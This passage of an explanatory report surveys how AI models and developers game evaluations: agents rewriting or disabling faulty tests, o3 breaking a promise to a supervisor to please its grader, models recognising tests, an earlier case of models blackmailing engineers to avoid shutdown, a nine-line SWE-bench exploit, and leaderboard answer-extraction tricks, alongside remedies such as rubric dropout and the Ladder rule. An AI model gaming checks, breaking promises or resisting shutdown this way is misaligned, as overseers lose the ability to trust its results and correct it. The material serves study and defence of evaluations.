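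More recent Claude models cheat less on the second set. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) reports cheating rates of 28 to 30% for Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, and 18% for Fable 5. Opus 4.1 cheated more than 50% of the time in Zhong and colleagues' experiment, but the two teams limited the models' attempts differently, which may explain part of the drop.

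Liang and colleagues also let the models use notes from earlier work in which a test really was out of date and updating it was right. Opus 4.8's rate rose from 29% to 74% with its own notes, while Fable 5's rose only from 18% to 19%. Opus 4.8 had learned a sound rule for one job and applied it to another where it was wrong. So an evaluator who controls the prompt and the files may still not control everything a model has learned about tests.

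### Saying what counts as success

Zhong and colleagues also varied the instructions. On a set of programming puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 92% when the prompt was loosely worded and 1% when the prompt told it to stop and explain any test that conflicted with the specification. The same change cut o3's pass rate from over 85% to 33%. The wording made no significant difference to performance on the original puzzles, so users lost little by using the stricter prompt.

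The strict prompt did much less on the software projects, where GPT-5 cheated on 66% of the tasks with contradictory tests under a looser prompt and 54% under the strict one. The 76% rate in the first set also came from a strict prompt. Letting the model end the task by asking for a human to step in helped more. GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, although Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less.

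Telling agents how they will be graded can also increase cheating. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test and forbade them to cheat on it. Of the agents who were also told that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 who were not told this. The first group worked alone and the second in teams, but this probably does not explain the difference, because agents working alone in a separate experiment cheated in only 7% of cases.

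The sentence accurately described how the grader worked but left out that the grader had a fault. When Vaid showed agents a teammate's accepted cheat with a note admitting that the test was faulty, the share who copied it fell from 86% to 44% for one OpenAI model and from 95% to 81% for another. Disclosing the fault reduced gaming here, perhaps because it made clear that passing the test was not the goal. Claude Opus 5.5 did not need the note, and reported the fault in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

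Phan and colleagues' benchmark measures cheating on tasks that look possible. It gives an agent a job, such as writing a story for an interviewer, and plants a clue that leads to something the agent should not use, such as another candidate's story. The prompt usually doesn't say outright that the agent should be honest. Across ten kinds of task, average scores ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. The researchers then added one of two reminders to the prompt for four agents.

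| Agent | Original prompt | "Submit your own work" | "Don't cheat!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 4% | 3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 16% | 13% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 37% | 22% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 80% | 59% |

One of the ten scores measures how far an agent's estimates shift towards the user's opinion, so these averages are not strictly rates of cheating. The differences between agents are still very large. A reminder almost solved the problem for GPT-6 Astra but had no reliable effect on Gemini 3.8 Flash.

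Reminders had also failed with o3 in 2025. METR found that, on one task, o3 planned to reward hack in 80% of runs under the original prompt. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces the results for four added instructions. The rate was still 80% when METR asked the model not to cheat, and 95% when METR asked it to use only methods the designer probably intended. With 20 runs per prompt, the difference between 80% and 95% is only three runs, but there is no sign that asking helped.

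Sometimes the goal in the prompt leads agents to cheat. In one chess test, the stated aim was to measure the agent's ability to beat the best chess programs, which no agent could do honestly. Phan and colleagues changed the aim to measuring its chess ability "with other players". GPT-6 Astra, which had cheated in 90% of 20 games, then cheated in 15%, and Claude Fable 5.1's rate fell from 30% to zero.

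An evaluator who clearly tells a model not to cheat may get honest results but learn less about how the model behaves in ordinary use, where few people think to give that instruction. Users aren't trying to measure that behavior, so they lose little by adding the instruction.

### Models that have learned what graders reward

A company that keeps its tests out of the prompt and the folder may already have revealed a great deal about its graders in training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied versions of o3, without safety training, that OpenAI had saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run. Some versions took graders into account without any encouragement. In one example, a user asked for a random odd number, and stray text mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones. A late version ignored the user's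 request and tried to satisfy the grader.

This one example does not show how much graders generally affect the model's behaviour. A capable model may also suspect that a rule in its prompt is a trap and change its behaviour as a result. The researchers therefore used training instead of a prompt to give the models this information. They generated fictional articles, memos and textbooks about what the grader rewarded, then trained two copies of each version of o3 on them. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these two preferences.

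Setting the grader against the leadership was necessary because a model that learned only about the grader might assume that the company wanted the same thing. It could then follow the grader out of loyalty to the company. Let *R* be how often a copy does *f*, which here means breaking a promise. The measure is

*R*(grader wants *f*, leadership does not) − *R*(leadership wants *f*, grader does not).

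A large positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

Each copy then took a coding test in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish the task. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise in about 300 runs.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded completion | Believed the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
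| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

"Believed" here means acted as though the documents were true. The late version's 87% was close to its rate before training on any of the documents, so learning that the grader rewarded completion hardly changed its behaviour. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty made it keep its promise nearly every time. In the early version, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting level, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty in general.

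The same pattern appeared in a second test, about falsifying reports, and in harmless matters of programming style, where the late version followed the grader's supposed preferences more than the early version did. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and the leadership, the gap changed relatively little during training. This makes it less likely that later versions had just become better at learning from documents.

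All this evidence about training comes from one run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks. Training on invented documents might also change a model in unintended ways. Højmark and colleagues found some support for their method in a different model that another group had trained to reward hack. On one question of style, that model's average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

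Telling models that graders reward honesty would have worked very well in this test. But the late version was honest because it expected to be graded, and it might behave differently if it thought no grader was present. The claim would also have to be true. If graders in later training kept rewarding finished tasks and missed broken promises, the model could learn that the documents were wrong.

### Dropping criteria at random

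Developers can try to make the grader harder to learn. For questions without a single right answer, such as requests for medical advice, they often use a rubric, a list of criteria with a weight for each. A grading model checks each answer against the list. Some criteria, such as "well-organized", appear in the rubrics for many different questions, so if the model being graded finds an easy way to satisfy one of them, it can reuse it on all those questions.

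Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, leave out a random selection of the criteria at each step of training. Let *w*ₖ be the weight of criterion *k*. Let *s*ₖ be 1 if the grader thinks the answer meets it and 0 if not, and let *m*ₖ be 1 if the criterion is kept at this step and 0 if it is dropped. The reward is

Σ *m*ₖ*w*ₖ*s*ₖ / Σ *m*ₖ*w*ₖ.

This is the weighted share of the kept criteria that the answer meets. At each step the model writes 16 answers to the same question, and the grader applies the same criteria to all of them so that the comparison is fair.

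Suppose a rubric has six criteria of equal weight, and three are dropped at random each time an answer is graded. An answer that meets only the three easiest criteria would score 50% on the full rubric. With three criteria dropped, it scores 100% in one of the 20 possible draws, zero in another, and either one-third or two-thirds in the other 18. Its average is still 50%, but this shortcut doesn't work every time. An answer that meets all six criteria gets full marks in every draw.

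Hiding the grading weights can lead people to spread their effort across the criteria because they dislike risk. A model in training has no salary at risk, so any benefit from hiding the weights must come from how random rewards affect its training updates. Yang and colleagues offer an explanation of this kind but treat it as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

They tested the method on models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). A cheap grader supplied the rewards, while a stronger one that cost 20 times as much regularly scored answers to a separate set of questions. The table gives the stronger grader's average scores late in training.

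| Model and subject | All criteria | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, medicine | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| 8 billion, science | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| 4 billion, medicine | 23.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| 4 billion, science | 41.6% | 47.0% | 43.7% |
| 1.7 billion, medicine | 16.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% |
| 1.7 billion, science | 34.4% | 36.8% | 37.8% |

The largest gain was 7 points, and in one case dropping half the criteria brought no gain. The developer would not have noticed the difference from the training rewards. On medicine, the cheap grader gave all three versions of the largest model about 98% on the training questions.

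Dropping criteria slowed the decline but did not stop it. On science, the largest model reached 67.5% under the ordinary method before falling by about 21 points. With half the criteria dropped, it reached 69.8% and then fell by about 16. A developer who stopped the ordinary training at its best point would have had a better model than one who dropped criteria and kept going. But the cheap grader's scores were still rising during the decline, so the developer would have needed another way to know when to stop.

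Dropping a criterion can also have little effect if a similar one stays on the list. If two similar criteria each have an independent 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues got better results by dropping similar criteria together.

Drawing criteria at random from a rubric cannot add one that its writers forgot. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models with a weak grader and a strong one. At regular intervals, they took the criteria the grader had just begun to credit and had three leading models check them. With the weak grader on medical questions, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

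Yet after training with the strong grader, the answers had not clearly improved. Judges who used the rubric preferred them to the original model's answers, but judges without a rubric preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The rubrics mainly rewarded answers for what they included, so the model could score well by adding more, and hiding some of the rubric weights would not have trained it to be brief.

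### Telling models the standard itself

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, both public, describe how the companies want their models to behave. They explain the aims of rules but omit most details of how graders score particular answers. A model told only that its code must pass the tests has no reason to report a faulty test. If it is also told that the user wants working software, it can identify when the tests no longer serve that purpose. ImpossibleBench's strict prompt worked on the puzzles by supplying this kind of information.

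Publishing the standard also lets users check a model's conduct against it and object to the standard itself, which they could not do if the company taught it only through private examples.

Dan-Cohen's distinction between rules for the public and rules for judges fits AI training fairly well, since a developer can give the model a rule of conduct and keep the grader's instructions separate. But Singer's objection that the real rules don't stay secret applies here too, because a model in reinforcement learning gets a great deal of experience with its graders. If they reward something that the specification forbids, telling the model the standard will not be enough to make it comply.

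Companies usually teach a model its specification by training it on examples of good behaviour, according to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) added an earlier stage in which the model trains on invented documents that discuss its specification. Two models later trained on identical examples could adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents had discussed. The extra stage also substantially reduced harmful behaviour by agents. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such behaviour from earlier tests, in which models in fictional dilemmas blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down.

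OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI. The effects tended to disappear after later training in reasoning, and in realistic tests it made little difference which documents the model had seen. The documents did not explain a specification, so the results are only indirect evidence against Li and colleagues' method.

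*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), a closer test, trained a model on documents about a charter of values. The model followed the charter 90% of the time when the later examples were ambiguous, but a small amount of conflicting data was enough to undermine this. It still stated the charter's motivations when asked, but no longer acted on them reliably. A developer that checked only whether the model could explain the charter would have missed the problem.

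In inoculation prompting, which Rogero describes, the developer tells the model during training that it is allowed to exploit flaws in the grader. When the model does so, it is following instructions, so training does not teach it to disobey. Rogero reports that this has worked better than some other remedies, but that researchers do not fully understand why and have found gaps in the method. It also requires the developer to admit to the model that the grader can be fooled.

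### When models recognise a test

Models can sometimes tell that they are being tested even when the evaluator says nothing about grading. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish records of tests from records of ordinary use, and the leading models scored well above chance. Four open-source models scored between 0.78 and 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Tests can be harder to hide than police patrols because artificial tasks are often recognizable.

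*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 said it suspected it was being evaluated in about 9% of the records from one evaluation. Such counts may be too low, because models may not mention their suspicions. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of the training of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 5% of sampled episodes, signals inside the model suggested that it was aware of a grader that neither it nor the prompt had mentioned.

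It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments with conflicting results. When researchers strengthened or weakened models' awareness of being tested, safety-related behaviour changed, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. Adding or removing written remarks about being tested had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models, but in another study it changed how often models took covert actions.

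Phan and colleagues found no sign that agents cheat less when they suspect a test. Agents cheated in 74.6% of the runs where they voiced a suspicion that someone was testing their honesty, and in 62.3% of the others. This does not mean that suspicion causes cheating, because an agent that searches its surroundings thoroughly is more likely to find both the planted clue and a reason to think someone planted it.

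Models' ability to recognise tests also makes it hard to tell whether safety training has worked. *The Evaluation Differential* gives an example in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models, trained models to reduce their covert behaviour. Covert behaviour fell in tests, but the models also became more aware of their situation, so some of the improvement may have come from recognising the tests.

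Evaluators can respond by making tests look more like ordinary work, or by comparing test results with records of real use. Højmark and colleagues used training to change what the model believed, so that they could leave the grader's preferences out of the test itself. They are unsure how long this will work, because a more capable model might notice that someone had altered its beliefs and hide its usual behaviour.

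## Telling AI developers how their models will be tested

Customers and investors often compare AI models by their scores on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a marking method. A company that knows a benchmark in advance can choose training data to suit it, submit whichever version of its model does best, and add software that helps the model score higher.

Some of these responses improve the model. If a benchmark tests how well models repair faulty programs, a company might train its model on thousands of other repairs, which would also help the programmers who use it. If the company instead trains on the benchmark's own repairs, the model may only reproduce memorized answers, yet its score can rise by the same amount.

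### Test items in the training data

Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, so a model may memorise published test questions and answers even if nobody intended it. *Glasseek* (2026), a paper on agents that search the web, calls this internal leakage. In external leakage, the agent looks up the answers during the test. An evaluator can reduce external leakage by blocking websites, but this doesn't remove answers the model has already memorised.

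The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, searched the records of its past tests for cheating. Hamin and Edelman reported the results in 2025.

| Benchmark | What models did | Share of runs solved by cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found answers online | At least 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Found a newer, repaired version of the code | At least 0.1% |
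| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks to pass the tests | At least 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's version) | Achieved the required effect without using the intended security flaw | At least 4.8% |

These figures leave out internal leakage, which is hard to detect from a test record because a remembered answer can look like one the model worked out.

The highest rate was on a benchmark that CAISI keeps partly private. One task required a model to use a particular flaw to make a server stop responding. According to CAISI, GPT-4o instead sent the server an endless stream of random data until it went down, and the grader accepted this. Keeping tasks private protects the answers, but a faulty grader can still accept a wrong solution.

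A company can also collect test questions while someone else is testing its model. If the model runs only on the company's computers, the evaluator has to send the questions there. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem at Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It estimates that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%.

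To measure how much such data helps, the researchers trained versions of a model with different amounts of it. Raising the share of Arena data in the training mix from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on a test set of similar questions from 23.5% to 49.9%, but helped little on other tasks. Arena questions come from real users, so some of the gain may be useful to them, but the small benefit on other tasks suggests that much of it came from adapting to one leaderboard.

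### Picking the best of many entries

The Arena also let some companies enter several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Singh and colleagues found that Meta entered 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

Scores depend partly on luck, such as which questions users happen to ask. If *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the measured scores of *n* equally good versions, with *n* at least 2, then

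E[max(*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ)] > E[*s*ₖ]

for any single version *k*. In words, the best of several scores is on average higher than a typical one. Suppose a company enters identical copies of one model, and each score has a standard error of 10 points. On average, the best of 10 copies will score about 15 points too high, and the best of 27 about 20 points too high.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the Arena with two identical copies of a small model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the gap could easily be luck, but a company that can discard the lower score benefits from such gaps every time. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

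How much developers gain by entering many versions is less certain. The paper gives the simulated gain as about 100 points for 10 versions in one place, and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. If the versions really differ, the top scorer may also be a better model. But Singh and colleagues point out that the version on the leaderboard was not guaranteed to be the one the company offered to customers.

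The Arena had not publicised the option of private testing, and the researchers found no private entries from academic laboratories. Companies that knew how the system worked had an advantage over those that took it at face value, as sophisticated parents did in Boston. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena, so they had an interest in the result. However, the experiment with identical copies does not depend on their opinion of the Arena.

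They recommend publishing every score, including those of private versions, and limiting how many versions a company can test at once, perhaps to three. Neither change would reveal test questions in advance, so neither would make it easier to train for them.

### Software that supplies the answers

In tests of agents, a company may enter a model together with its own software. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* describes three entries in which that software gave the model improper help:

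- OpenBlock's OB-1 contained encrypted solutions. The company later apologised.
- QuantFlow's Pilot uploaded the test files for each task. The company said this was an accident.
- ForgeCode's agent sometimes downloaded a solution and put it in the instructions it wrote for itself.

Terminal-Bench now requires a full record of every successful attempt and has an AI judge look for cheating. It plans to publish the judge's code so that companies can check their entries before submitting them. A company could use the code to look for ways of cheating that the judge misses, but also to find out why the judge might wrongly flag an honest entry.

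*Benchmarks as Software*, an audit of Terminal-Bench, found that changing the software around an OpenAI model, even to another legitimate setup, could lower its accuracy by up to 29.9 percentage points, though a larger budget for each task closed the gap. A model's score is hard to interpret unless the evaluator also publishes the software and limits used in the test.

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, a program built to find out how high an agent could score on a benchmark without doing the work. BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular agent benchmarks and achieved nearly perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks without solving a single task. On SWE-bench, which asks agents to repair software, nine lines of code were enough to make every test pass. The agent could add a file that the testing program loaded automatically, and the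 file changed each result to a pass.

BenchJack measures how much an entrant could cheat, which may be much more than most entrants try to. But some weaknesses have affected published scores. Wang, Li and colleagues cite the model IQuest-Coder-V1, whose developer claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench. The model had obtained roughly a quarter of its correct answers by copying fixes from the project's history.

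The same program can help designers repair a benchmark by attacking it again after each fix. On four benchmarks without fatal design flaws, this process reduced the share of tasks open to such attacks from nearly 100% to under 10%.

### Why a held-out test still leaks

Evaluators often respond to these problems with a held-out test, whose items or answers they keep from the companies. Some of these tests leak through carelessness. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes an agent that found the hidden tests and the official repair in a folder it could read. The agent submitted that repair after checking that its own files matched it exactly.

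A test's answers can leak through its scores, even if nobody outside ever sees the answers themselves. If a held-out test has 4,000 yes-or-no questions and its leaderboard reports exact scores, a company could answer "no" to everything, then change one answer at a time to "yes". The score would rise if the right answer was "yes" and fall if it was "no". After 4,000 changes, the company would know every answer without having improved its model.

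Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a faster way to get started:

1. Submit many sets of random answers.
2. Keep the sets that score above 50%.
3. For each question, choose the answer that most of the kept sets give.

Each kept set is right slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. With 400 random submissions, the combined answers would get about 57% of the 4,000 questions right on average, while testing 400 answers one at a time would give only 55%. On fresh questions, the combined answers would get only 50% right.

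A company can do this without meaning to. If it repeatedly adjusts its model and keeps the changes that raise the score, it will keep some that happened to suit the hidden items. Competition sites such as Kaggle limit how often people can submit, and they rank the final entries on a separate set of answers. This protects the final ranking, but scores on the public leaderboard can still be inflated.

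### The Ladder rule

Blum and Hardt's solution is to report a new score only when it beats the best so far by a set margin. Let *e*ₜ be the error rate of submission *t* on the held-out items, *R*ₜ the rate that the leaderboard reports, and *η* the margin. The rule is

*R*ₜ = *e*ₜ, rounded to the nearest multiple of *η*, if *e*ₜ < *R*ₜ₋₁ − *η*;

*R*ₜ = *R*ₜ₋₁ otherwise.

The first submission always gets a score. With a margin of one percentage point, five submissions might go as follows.

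| Submission | Actual error on held-out items | Error that the Ladder reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30% |
| 2 | 29.6% | 30% |
| 3 | 28.7% | 29% |
| 4 | 28.9% | 29% |
| 5 | 27.4% | 27% |

After the second submission, the company learns only that it has not improved enough. It cannot tell whether the change helped slightly or did harm, so it cannot gather hints about the hidden answers. Each new score must also be at least one point lower than the last, so the leaderboard can show only about 100 improvements, however many times the company submits.

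Blum and Hardt measure how large the gap can be between the reported error and the true error of the best submission so far. For *k* submissions and *n* held-out items, the gap on an ordinary leaderboard can grow in proportion to √(*k*/*n*). Under the Ladder rule, it grows no faster than ((log *k*)/*n*)^(1/3). Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the first figure by 10 and the second by about 1.26. No rule can guarantee a gap smaller than the order of √((log *k*)/*n*).

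The rule withholds feedback from honest developers too, since a real improvement of half a point gets no new score. To see whether this would distort rankings, Blum and Hardt applied a version that sets its margin automatically to 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition, and the rankings hardly changed. This suggests that the rule does little harm, but because the competition had little overfitting, the test doesn't show how much the rule would help in practice. The evidence for its benefits comes from the mathematics and from simulated attacks like the one with random answers.

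The simplest version keeps a separate record for each competitor and assumes that nobody uses several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of held-out items needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. A company with ten accounts could therefore force the organiser to hold about ten times as many items. A company that privately enters 27 versions of a model gets much the same advantage, unless the organiser treats those entries as one competitor. Blum and Hardt also describe a version of the method that avoids this problem by keeping a record for each place on the leaderboard.

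The Ladder limits only what scores reveal. It cannot stop a company from saving the questions that reach its own computers.

### Faults and privileges in private tests

Outsiders can check a public benchmark for mistakes. *Benchmarks as Software* found defects in 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks. Correcting them raised agents' scores by up to 12 percentage points, although the ranking of the 19 agents stayed nearly the same. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified after an internal audit found flawed tests in 59.4% of the problems it examined, according to R&D World. If a private test has similar faults, customers have to rely on its owner to find them.

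Private tests also raise the question of who gets to see them. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks when an organisation hides some or all of its evaluation. A dispute over the FrontierMath benchmark had already made one of these risks obvious. Epoch AI, a research organisation, built FrontierMath from hundreds of unpublished problems that can take mathematicians hours or days to solve. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, whereas earlier models had solved under 2%. Epoch AI then disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions.

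Some mathematicians who wrote problems did not know about OpenAI's role. In January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI said that a contract had prevented earlier disclosure, and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the mathematicians. He said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch AI was holding back a separate set to check OpenAI's results.

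No public evidence shows that OpenAI broke this agreement. But a company can benefit from seeing a test without training on it, for instance by using the problems to choose between versions of a model. In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the released version of o3, which scored about 10%. This does not prove that the first score came from privileged access, because OpenAI had used a different version of the model, probably with more computing power, and an earlier set of problems. Competitors and customers could not check for themselves, since they had neither the problems nor the model that OpenAI had tested.

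An evaluator can reduce these drawbacks without publishing everything. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends publishing the test conditions and sharing records from a representative sample of tasks, while holding back others. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, and it noticed the difference only because they had published their records.

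### The US government's unpublished review

The US government has kept most of its plans for testing models private. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order on advanced AI that called for a "classified benchmarking process" to assess models' cyber capabilities. The order directed agencies to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", according to the U.S. Senate's *CAISI Letter* (2026). The letter asked about reports that the government had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models.

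On 4 August the White House showed several technology companies a framework for voluntary reviews of AI models before release. It had no plans to publish the document, according to Forlini's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the public did not know which models the framework covered, what the thresholds were or which "trusted partners" would get early access to the most powerful models. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported a worry in the industry that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

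Protect Democracy, a non-profit, asked four agencies for the framework, the names of participants and the legal authority for the programme, and sued them on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act. According to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), the group supports rigorous safety testing but objects that the executive branch is influencing which models companies release, and who can use them, without oversight from Congress or the public. The group argued in its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) that the records would lose their value within weeks because new models were already going through the review.

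Other groups also asked for publication. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) warned that a lack of accountability would probably reduce public trust in the government. The experiments on trust give this prediction only mixed support, but the companies' reluctance to volunteer is a more immediate problem.

On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, which came to 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index that the government provided:

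| Records withheld | Pages | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity law, internal deliberations |
| A draft executive order, dated 24 May | 7 | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners | 46 | National security, a cybersecurity law, commercial secrets |

The public therefore has the June order, general descriptions of the framework, and the titles, dates and lengths of some documents. The Information reported that the refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's grounds by 6 November.

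None of those grounds is explicitly about gaming by developers, and preventing gaming would be a poor reason for this arrangement. The companies at the August meeting had already seen a draft of the framework, and some of them are among those best able to train towards a test. Withholding the framework from the public doesn't stop them from doing so, and it puts smaller competitors at a disadvantage. The national security argument might still justify hiding some details, such as which attacks the government tests for, because those details could help foreign hackers.

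### Publishing the standard without the questions

A government or private evaluator can publish what it tests and the pass mark while keeping the test items secret. Companies then know which skills matter, and outsiders can argue over whether the standard is too strict or too lenient. If the evaluator also publishes each model's score, anyone can see whether it applied the same pass mark to every company. Publishing the items would let outsiders find faulty questions, but it would also let companies train on the answers.

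A published pass mark can still encourage gaming. When a test measures a dangerous ability, such as hacking, a company may want its model to score low enough to avoid extra restrictions. It could remove the ability, which would be an improvement. It could also train the model to do badly on anything that resembles the test, or enter many versions and report the one that happened to score lowest. Knowing the exact items would make it easier to suppress the right answers without removing the ability. Knowing only the subject and the pass mark would help the company less, especially if the evaluator tested every version and changed the items regularly.

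Faulty test items are still a problem when only the standard is public. The evaluator can let an independent auditor inspect the current items. It can also publish old items once it has replaced them with different kinds of tasks.

In the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (August 2026), senators asked the administration for much the same division. They wanted a public framework with clear standards, and an unclassified account of current policy with a classified annex if necessary. The withheld framework is only seven pages long, so it is unlikely to contain many test items. If it mainly sets out which models the review covers and how the process works, the government could probably publish much of it without revealing any test items to companies.
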